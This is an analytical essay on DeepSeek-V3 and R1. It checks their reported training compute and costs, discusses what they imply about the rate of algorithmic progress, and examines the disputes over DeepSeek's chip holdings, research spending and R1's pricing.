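# What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 showed about the pace of algorithmic progress in AI

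## The two models and the question they raised

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both performed close to the best American models then available. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's training cost about $5.6 million, far less than most observers thought such a model needed. A dispute began over whether the cost of training AI had fallen faster than earlier experience would have predicted.

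### From V2 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia processors in 2021, then set DeepSeek up as a separate company in 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business in it. The analysis puts DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025. Few people outside the field noticed an earlier DeepSeek model, V2, when it was released in May 2024, although it already had two of the design ideas that later kept V3's costs down.

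V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that processes each token (a word or part of a word) with only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 led both on mathematics and competition programming, but it scored slightly below Claude on software engineering, and below both on factual questions in English.

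People who follow the field noticed the training cost at once. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, singled it out as by far the most interesting detail. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Training Llama had taken about eleven times as many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), and Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model.

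The wider public paid attention only when R1 came out. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this type, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed within about four months. DeepSeek published scores for both models on eleven benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted o1 ahead on six of them. It expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because a laboratory chooses which of its own scores to publish.

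On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered. NBC DFW attributed the sell-off to worries about competition from DeepSeek. Investors feared that if good models needed little computing, demand for Nvidia's chips would shrink. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* disputes this explanation, noting that the fall came a week after the release and that DeepSeek had itself used Nvidia chips. It suggests that traders had heard early about tariffs on chips from Taiwan, which Donald Trump announced later that day, but offers no proof of a leak. Whatever the cause, the fall is poor evidence about training efficiency, since V3's cost figure had been public for a month.

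### Training compute and the compute multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of it usually goes to pretraining, in which the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in a large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 96% of the model's reported chip time.

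To make R1, DeepSeek added a reinforcement learning stage to the same pretrained network. In this stage, the model repeatedly receives a question, often in mathematics or programming, and writes a set of answers. A program checks them, for instance by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the code. An update to the parameters then makes the answers that scored above the set's average more likely and the rest less likely. Epoch AI counted about 8,000 such updates. They produced a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, mostly Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company dealt with this. It started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a broader set of examples that included ordinary writing, and ended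 with another round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness.

Researchers have found that, with everything else held equal, a model's performance rises smoothly as training compute grows, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, Dario Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers. Each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks a model solves, so a $1 million model solves 20%, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

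A method with a compute multiplier of 2 halves the compute needed for the same result. The 40% score would then cost $5 million instead of $10 million. A company that kept spending $10 million would get what $20 million bought before, which on this curve is a score of about 46%. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, reports that the leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. If the effects of separate improvements are independent, their multipliers multiply, so four of 1.2 together are worth slightly more than 2.

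Such discoveries add up to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Better methods and better data count towards it, but better chips do not. Because data count, Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress" in a later essay. The definition matters for DeepSeek because a training bill can shrink through fewer operations or cheaper ones, and only a fall in the number of operations is algorithmic progress in this sense. Amodei's multipliers are broader, since they include running the same model more efficiently on the same hardware. Amodei also notes that new generations of chips shift the curve in the same way.

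The multiplier may also vary with scale. For some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, the factor by which they cut compute grows with the amount of compute used, rather than staying constant as in the textbook picture. The Epoch AI essay cites an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. We can't infer much about DeepSeek from these particular factors, because the training runs were many millions of times smaller than V3's, but the experiment does show that a multiplier measured at one size of run may be wrong at another.

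### Catching up and moving the frontier

In Amodei's example, a multiplier can yield the same score for less money or a better score for the same money. These two uses correspond to two measures of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the gain in the most advanced models' capability that better methods produce at a given amount of compute.

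Catch-up progress is much easier to observe than progress at the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fixes a level of capability, identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the compute requirement falls from one to the next. This method doesn't work at the frontier, because no earlier model has reached that level. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how well the newest model would have turned out with the same compute and last year's methods, and companies rarely spend a frontier budget on finding out.

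In practice the two differ, mainly because a follower has help that a leader lacks. They would be the same quantity on a smooth curve with parallel shifts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with little compute can gain ground: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of those companies' models, which is usually called distillation. Only inventing better methods gives it a chance of overtaking the leader. Copying can be quick even when the leader publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Distillation lowers the compute needed for a capability that a larger model already has, but does little to make a higher one reachable. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP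 to train, distillation may produce a similar model with much less compute, but it does not improve the next model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

So V3 is direct evidence only about catch-up progress. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months earlier. If V3 matched it with much less compute, then the compute needed to reach GPT-4o's level had fallen. The comparison alone doesn't show how good a model DeepSeek's methods would produce with ten times the compute, or whether that model would beat what OpenAI or Anthropic could train with the same resources. V3 is still indirect evidence about the frontier, because DeepSeek published its methods and anyone can try them in a larger run. Amodei expected US companies to do that with any of the methods they had not already found. How much they would gain depends on whether the multipliers hold at that scale.

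R1 is weaker evidence about the long-run rate, although it attracted more attention. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and every company was spending little on it. Amodei judged that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that for a while several companies with a strong pretrained model could therefore produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Patel and colleagues gave a similar explanation and expected catching up to take longer as spending rose. If they were right, the technique's newness was a major reason DeepSeek caught up in four months.

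The rate matters for forecasts because the faster the required compute falls, the sooner companies can afford systems far more capable than today's, including, on some forecasts, ones that match people at most intellectual work. It matters for chip policy because the US restricts China's access to computing power, and rapid catch-up progress shortens how long a chip advantage keeps a given capability out of reach.

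### Three readings of early 2025

Within weeks, people who mostly accepted DeepSeek's published figures had drawn incompatible conclusions from them. At the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach GPT-4o's level would fall over time. The argument is about whether V3 used more, less or about as much compute as that trend predicts.

Jeffrey Emanuel, a former professional investor, saw V3 as a large break from the trend. In an essay arguing for betting against Nvidia's shares, he treated the models as a breakthrough that had caught the leading laboratories by surprise. His most widely repeated figure was that V3 had been around 45 times more efficient to train than its competition. Willison quoted it in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* and commented that this was bad news for anyone selling GPUs. The figure is about four times the factor in Karpathy's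 comparison with Llama, so the size of the supposed break depends heavily on the competitor chosen. Yasir Atalan, writing for the Washington policy institute CSIS in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, also saw a sudden change in efficiency, but he expected it to increase demand for chips because cheaper training would bring in more projects.

Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He argued that costs for a given quality had already been falling several-fold a year (his own guess was about four). V3 appeared well after the American models it resembled had finished training, and he thought it was still somewhat worse than they were. A later, weaker model should be much cheaper, and these two factors leave little or nothing of V3's lower cost to explain. Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the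 expected reduction. He runs a direct competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so the conclusion suited him. That is a reason to check his inputs, especially the assumed rate and the judgement that V3 was worse, but his reasoning from them is sound.

Epoch AI instead compared DeepSeek with the efficiency that the leading US laboratories had reached privately. Its best guess, in the newsletter issue that examined R1's training, was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is compatible with Amodei's position, and his remark that DeepSeek's costs were on trend at best and "probably not even that" partly supports it. It could also be compatible with Emanuel's. If the American companies had been improving faster than their publications revealed, then outsiders had underestimated the pace of progress, and V3 could be well ahead of the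 trend they expected but still behind the laboratories' unpublished results.

Patel and colleagues disputed the last step. They thought algorithmic progress regularly brings costs as low as V3's, and said that nobody should be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025. But they credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and capability first. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether DeepSeek was first anywhere or only first in public, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the training compute of the models in question. Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

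## Checking the reported training compute

Amodei, Emanuel and the others mostly took DeepSeek's figures as given, but many people did not. Fortune (2025) quoted one sceptic who put little trust in what Chinese companies say, and the suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its training costs became a controversy after R1's release. Outsiders can't inspect the training run, but DeepSeek published enough about V3 for them to calculate whether the claimed compute is physically reasonable.

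### The figures for V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip that Nvidia altered to comply with US limits on sales to China. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company divides the work into three stages:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
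| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension trained the model to handle texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Post-training turned it into an assistant that gives answers people prefer.

DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures by multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so the hours are what need checking. Some of the best-known criticism was about which costs to count. Gavin Baker, a hedge fund manager whom Fortune also quoted, called the $6 million figure misleading because it left out earlier research and experiments, and Patel and colleagues objected on similar grounds. These objections are compatible with every number in the table being true.

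The reported GPU hours agree with the rest of DeepSeek's account. The company says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. This is weak evidence, since anyone inventing the figures would have made them agree too. A more informative check is to calculate how fast each chip must have been running and compare that with its maximum speed.

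### How fast the chips must have run

Passing one token forward through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, a rule that Nvidia's engineers also use in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). For V3's pretraining this gives

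6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 2.664 million GPU-hours equal 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the total operations by those seconds gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Dividing that speed by the chip's peak speed gives the hardware utilization, the share of the peak that the run achieved. Epoch AI used a peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP per second and got about 23%.

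A common mistake is to put V3's 671 billion total parameters into the formula instead of the 37 billion active ones. The result implies that each chip ran at about four times the peak speed that Epoch AI used, which makes an ordinary claim look fraudulent.

The percentage also depends on the version of the H800. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe version, which plugs into a standard expansion slot, but this was probably wrong. The V3 report describes groups of eight chips joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink and NVSwitch connections, which is typical of the faster SXM version. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, says that the company uses the SXM version.

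DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers, but it kept some parts of the network in the slower format. The chips' maximum speed for this training run therefore lies between their 8-bit and 16-bit peaks. The simple formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues put the full computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula, which raises the training total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

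| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilization, simple formula | Utilization, attention included |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe version, 8-bit: 1,500 | 23% | 26% |
| SXM version, 8-bit: about 1,980 | 17% | 20% |
| SXM version, 16-bit: about 990 | 35% | 39% |

All of these percentages are believable. A result above 100% would have proved the claim false, and one close to 100% would have been very suspicious. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in Karpathy's comparison, has a similar rate. Willison reports that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million GPU-hours. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, so the same formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 328 trillion per second for each chip, slightly below DeepSeek's 343 trillion. V3 used about an eleventh of Llama's chip time because its training required about an eleventh of the operations, so DeepSeek did not need to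 get an unusual amount of work out of each chip.

Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had taken so much GPU time, and attributed this to communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at almost every layer. Epoch AI roughly estimated that sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone could have taken 11 days over the slower network links. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had not done much of it during computation and over faster links. Nvidia's engineers report that in designs like V3's, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimizes it. They also found that matrix multiplication, which the chips are built for, took up less than half of V3's running time but about 70% of Llama's.

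### Other routes to the same number

Zhao and colleagues also published measurements from training V3 on 2,048 chips. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours. They report a speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which matches the speed implied by 250 billion operations per token. These figures come from the same company, so they can't prove it was honest, but a false account would have had to stay consistent across two technical papers, down to the seconds per training step.

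Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used general formulas for the compute needed to train a Transformer. He estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek remarkably good. Part of the agreement is luck, because two of his choices have opposite effects. He counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total relative to the usual convention. He also assumes that V3 mostly trained on passages of 32,000 tokens, a length DeepSeek introduced only after pretraining, and this inflates the compute for attention. With the usual count and passages of 4,096 tokens, the length Zhao and colleagues assume, his formulas give about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That matches the figure with attention included, so the approach supports DeepSeek's operation count. His GPU-hours estimate is weaker support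 because it depends on the speed he assumed for a typical chip.

### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Anyone can check the size of the model, because DeepSeek released its parameters for download. Epoch AI did this using the published configuration file. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 selectable experts each, and every expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Together, these experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The number of active parameters can be calculated from the same file, because each token goes to eight of the selectable experts in each of these layers, plus one expert that all tokens share.

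Neither the number of training tokens nor the chip time leaves such a trace. If DeepSeek had really trained on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours as it reported, the calculated utilization would be the same, so nobody could detect the lie this way. The arithmetic does rule out a large understatement of the hours alone, unless the chips ran very inefficiently. At 10% of the SXM version's 8-bit peak, for example, the same work would have taken about 4.6 million hours and cost roughly $9 million.

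Epoch AI considered the reported 14.8 trillion training tokens reasonable for a model of V3's scale, and the figure is close to Meta's 15 trillion. Even with twice as many tokens, V3 would have used less than a fifth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. However, the dispute about V3 is over differences of about a factor of two, so an error that large would change the estimated rate of progress.

Some people also concluded that V3's reported compute must be too low because Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, used about twice as much and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that Llama lacked several of V3's design improvements. The objection works only if methods had not improved much between the two models, which is the point in dispute.

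Some also claimed that DeepSeek had better chips than it admitted. According to CTV News, US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had access to large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters for export controls but hardly affects the compute estimate. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to the H100 except for slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that V3's main calculations did not use. Training on H100s would have taken the same number of operations, though the faster links might have saved some hours.

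### Estimating R1, and then learning the answer

DeepSeek did not at first publish a cost for R1. Epoch AI estimated it in January 2025 from the amount of text the model generated during reinforcement learning, multiplying the number of updates, the questions per update, the answers per question and the average answer length. Epoch AI read about 8,000 updates and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer from the charts in the R1 paper. The paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per update and 64 answers per question, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter per token, four for generating the text and four for learning from it, the total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining.

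Epoch AI's $1 million estimate at first covered only R1-Zero, the preliminary model. The later stages might have cost as much again, but the batch size, which Epoch AI named as the largest uncertainty, might also have been smaller than assumed. Epoch AI thought a batch half as large was quite plausible, so it kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's training on top of V3.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a total of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating example answers for a later training stage took 5,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on 512 chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000.

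Epoch AI's estimate was thus more than three times too high for R1 as a whole, and about five times too high for R1-Zero. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes the batch size, which makes it possible to see where the error came from:

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
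| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch AI assumed about a hundred times too many answers. Its cost estimate was only five times too high because it also overestimated the chips' speed, which offset most of the first error. The chips did far less arithmetic per second than in pretraining. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and each chip ran at about a twentieth of its pretraining speed. The average may have been higher, since DeepSeek let answers run to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536, but even at 10,000 tokens, each chip would have run at only about an eighth of its pretraining speed. Epoch AI had considered a fivefold drop in speed and dismissed it as unrealistic.

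Such low speeds make sense given how the training ran. The model generates each answer one token at a time, and many chips may sit idle until the longest answers finish. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, and the 198 hours work out to about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's public service, a single answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes.

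Epoch AI had also checked its estimate against DeepSeek's prices for generated text, which implied a cost of $600,000 to $2.2 million for 2 trillion tokens. This check could not expose the mistake, even though it appeared to confirm the estimate, because it used the same guessed number of tokens. V3's estimate is more reliable because DeepSeek had published every major input. When a developer discloses less, an outside estimate can be wrong by a large factor even if two methods agree, and a dollar estimate can be roughly right while the FLOP estimate is far off.

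### What the $294,000 paid for

The $294,000 covers only turning V3's pretrained network into R1, but several news reports treated it as the cost of building R1 from scratch. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* put the training costs at that sum "all told" and compared it with Amodei's projection that a future model might cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly stated that the sum came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

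R1's chip time was also misreported. A Reuters report carried by CTV News said R1 had trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost $82,000 at $2 an hour. That total leaves out the time spent on R1-Zero and the example answers. Adding all 147,000 of R1's GPU-hours to V3's 2.788 million gives about 2.94 million, or $5.87 million, of which R1's own training makes up 5%.

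## Deciding which costs to count

The $5.87 million for V3 and R1 covers only the computing for the runs that produced the two models. Many commentators compared it with sums that covered other things, mixing up four quantities. The final-run cost is the price of the computing for the run that produced the released model. Research and development compute also includes the laboratory's other computing during development, such as small test runs, failed runs and models it never releases. The cost of the chips is what a company spends on buying and running its hardware, whatever it uses the hardware for. The price to users is what the company charges per million tokens.

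| Measure | DeepSeek | US comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | V3: $5.6 million (disclosed hours, assumed $2 an hour) | Llama 3.1 405B: $62 million (disclosed hours, same assumed price) |
| All research and development compute | Unknown | OpenAI, 2024: about $5 billion (estimate by Epoch AI) |
| Buying and running chips | $1.6 billion for servers, $944 million to operate them (estimate by Patel and colleagues, disputed) | OpenAI, 2024: owned few chips, rented about $6.8 billion of computing (estimate by Epoch AI) |
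| Price per million output tokens | R1: $2.19 (published) | o1: $60 (published) |

Comparisons within a row make sense. For example, o1's price was 27 times R1's. Dividing OpenAI's research budget by the cost of V3's final run gives about 900, but that ratio isn't useful because it compares costs from different rows.

The US figures also vary in quality. Meta published Llama's GPU-hours, but Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's spending from press reports about documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's portion of a research bill that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion, guessing that the period was two years. It could only estimate that the final training run of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that V3 matched, used between 1 × 10^25 and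 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times V3's total.

### What came before the final run

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek wrote next to its $5.6 million total that the sum covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to measure its effect. Many readers missed this caveat. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, argued in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the figure was misleading, and added the caveat only after someone pointed it out to him.

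Lambert explained why the omitted part is large. A laboratory usually tests its ideas in thousands of small runs, with perhaps 1 to 7 billion parameters, and uses only the ideas that work in a big run. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for Tülu 3. For V3, he guessed that the pretraining experiments had used two to four times the reported compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is another $11 million to $22 million. This estimate excludes side projects, such as the early R1-type model that wrote reasoning examples for V3.

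Better evidence on how laboratories divide their compute arrived in 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' final runs had cost, and added OpenAI's figures from 2024:

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
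|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies are solid, but the final runs' shares of them are less certain. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each released model, then converted it to dollars using an assumed chip speed and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

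If DeepSeek divided its spending as these three companies did, the cost of V3's final run implies $25 million to $58 million of research and development compute. DeepSeek's other releases from the same period would add to this. Lambert's guess gives a lower range of $17 million to $28 million, including the final run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, which would mean at least $28 million for V3. All of these amounts are several times the famous figure for the final run but far below $1 billion.

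### How many chips DeepSeek had

The much larger sums in the debate come from an estimate of DeepSeek's hardware. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, its parent fund, and the two used them for trading, research, training and serving users. heise online's *DeepSeek* breaks the 50,000 down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and lists another 10,000 older A100s. Some people, including Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described all 50,000 as H100s, though heise online thinks Wang may simply have misunderstood.

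The estimate is based on SemiAnalysis's own model of chip supply, and no document from DeepSeek supports it. The $1.6 billion for servers comes to $32,000 per Hopper chip, close to the $30,000 that Lambert assumed for an H100 alone. The $944 million for operation must cover several years, since Lambert put electricity for a cluster of 10,000 chips at a little over $10 million a year, which would make it about $50 million a year for 50,000 chips. Patel and colleagues seem to have been surer of a lower number, writing that they were "confident" DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history. They also described many of the H20s as still on order.

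Later evidence has not confirmed the estimate. In March 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that serving V3 and R1 cost it $87,072 a day at $2 per GPU-hour, which corresponds to an average of 1,814 H800s. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek moved some of these chips to research and training at night, when demand fell. These figures and V3's 2,048-chip training cluster show that the company had at least a few thousand chips, but they don't set an upper limit. US officials claimed that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, which would support part of the estimate, but Nvidia disputed the claim.

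A transcript leaked in July 2026 suggests a smaller fleet. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answers investors' questions at a meeting in May. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year. High-Flyer's share of the hardware could explain some of the difference from the 2025 estimate, and so could the H20, which does much less arithmetic than an H100. But that estimate includes 20,000 H100s and H800s, not counting the new deliveries, so the two accounts can hardly both be right unless High-Flyer had most of those chips.

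Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it in the report that Fortune (2026) carried. Liang was also raising money and had reasons to stress a shortage of chips. Still, reported spending fits his account. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (黄, 2026), cites figures from The Information that put DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These sums cover rented servers and purchased equipment, but not what DeepSeek or High-Flyer had bought before 2025. The $1.6 billion estimate for early 2025 therefore remains possible, but it should be quoted as one firm's estimate.

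Lambert's figure for a year of operations, about $500 million, depends on the same uncertain estimate of the fleet. He reasoned that computing alone must cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, then added electricity and a large staff, since the V3 report lists 139 technical authors. Staff can't have been a big part of the total. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 139 of them would earn $14 million to $28 million. Nearly all of the $500 million is therefore hardware. The $170 million reported for 2025 is about a third of Lambert's total, but it excludes wages and the use of chips the company already had.

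### Comparisons that mislead

The $5.6 million figure is what it would cost to rent V3's 2,048 chips for eight weeks. Buying them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. But The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported that DeepSeek claimed to have spent less than $6 million on the chips used to train its model. TechSpot described investors' fears in similar terms, writing that if DeepSeek could train its model without spending billions on GPUs, other companies might too. The billions that US companies spend on GPUs, however, pay for years of experiments, many models and service to hundreds of millions of users.

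Commentators also often compared V3 with GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 had cost more than $100 million. Altman did not specify which costs he meant. Even if he meant only the final run, GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, so the comparison includes the whole field's progress in between and any change in the price of computing. It therefore can't show that DeepSeek was about 18 times more efficient than OpenAI was in December 2024.

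Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* made the same mistake in reverse, arguing that the $1.6 billion of hardware undermined the idea that DeepSeek had trained its model with dramatically less investment. If DeepSeek did own that much hardware, it was much richer than its public image suggested. But a laboratory with 50,000 chips can still do an efficient run on 2,048 of them, and V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours regardless of how many chips DeepSeek owned.

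Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, more carefully called the sum a marginal cost, separate from buying the computers, building a data centre and hiring staff. He compared it with training costs of tens or hundreds of millions for leading American models. Total spending can also be compared. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That 2025 budget was about a hundred times DeepSeek's reported infrastructure spending for the year. If DeepSeek kept spending at the rate of the first seven months of 2026, the ratio for that year would be closer to 18.

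### What R1's low price shows

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Prices include a markup as well as the cost of serving the model, so this 27-fold gap doesn't show that R1 was 27 times more efficient. Epoch AI rounded the gap to 30 and attributed most of it to OpenAI's large markup, since it believed DeepSeek was selling close to cost. Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek was selling at cost, to gain market share. They added that Google already offered a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for considerably less than R1.

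DeepSeek's own price list shows that price follows cost only loosely. R1 and V3 have the same architecture, so a token costs about the same to generate with either, apart from the extra attention computation in R1's longer answers. Yet R1's price was twice V3's regular price of $1.10 and seven times the discounted $0.30 that DeepSeek charged for V3 in January 2025.

The company's disclosure of March 2025 makes it possible to estimate the markup. Over 24 hours its servers took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. For 56.3% of the input, they could reuse stored results from earlier requests. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists R1's prices, from which the day's theoretical revenue follows:

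| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, stored results reused | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | | | $562,000 |

This revenue is about 6.5 times the $87,072 serving cost. DeepSeek reported a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. R1's list price was therefore well above the cost of the chips that served it, contrary to what Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues had assumed about a month earlier.

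The revenue was hypothetical, however, because DeepSeek charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. According to 黄, revenue for January to July 2026 was about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times the total for 2025, which puts 2025 revenue near $7 million. At the disclosed volume, a year of sales at R1 prices would have brought in $205 million, and a year of serving would have cost $32 million. So DeepSeek probably ran its service at a loss overall, even though each paid R1 token was profitable.

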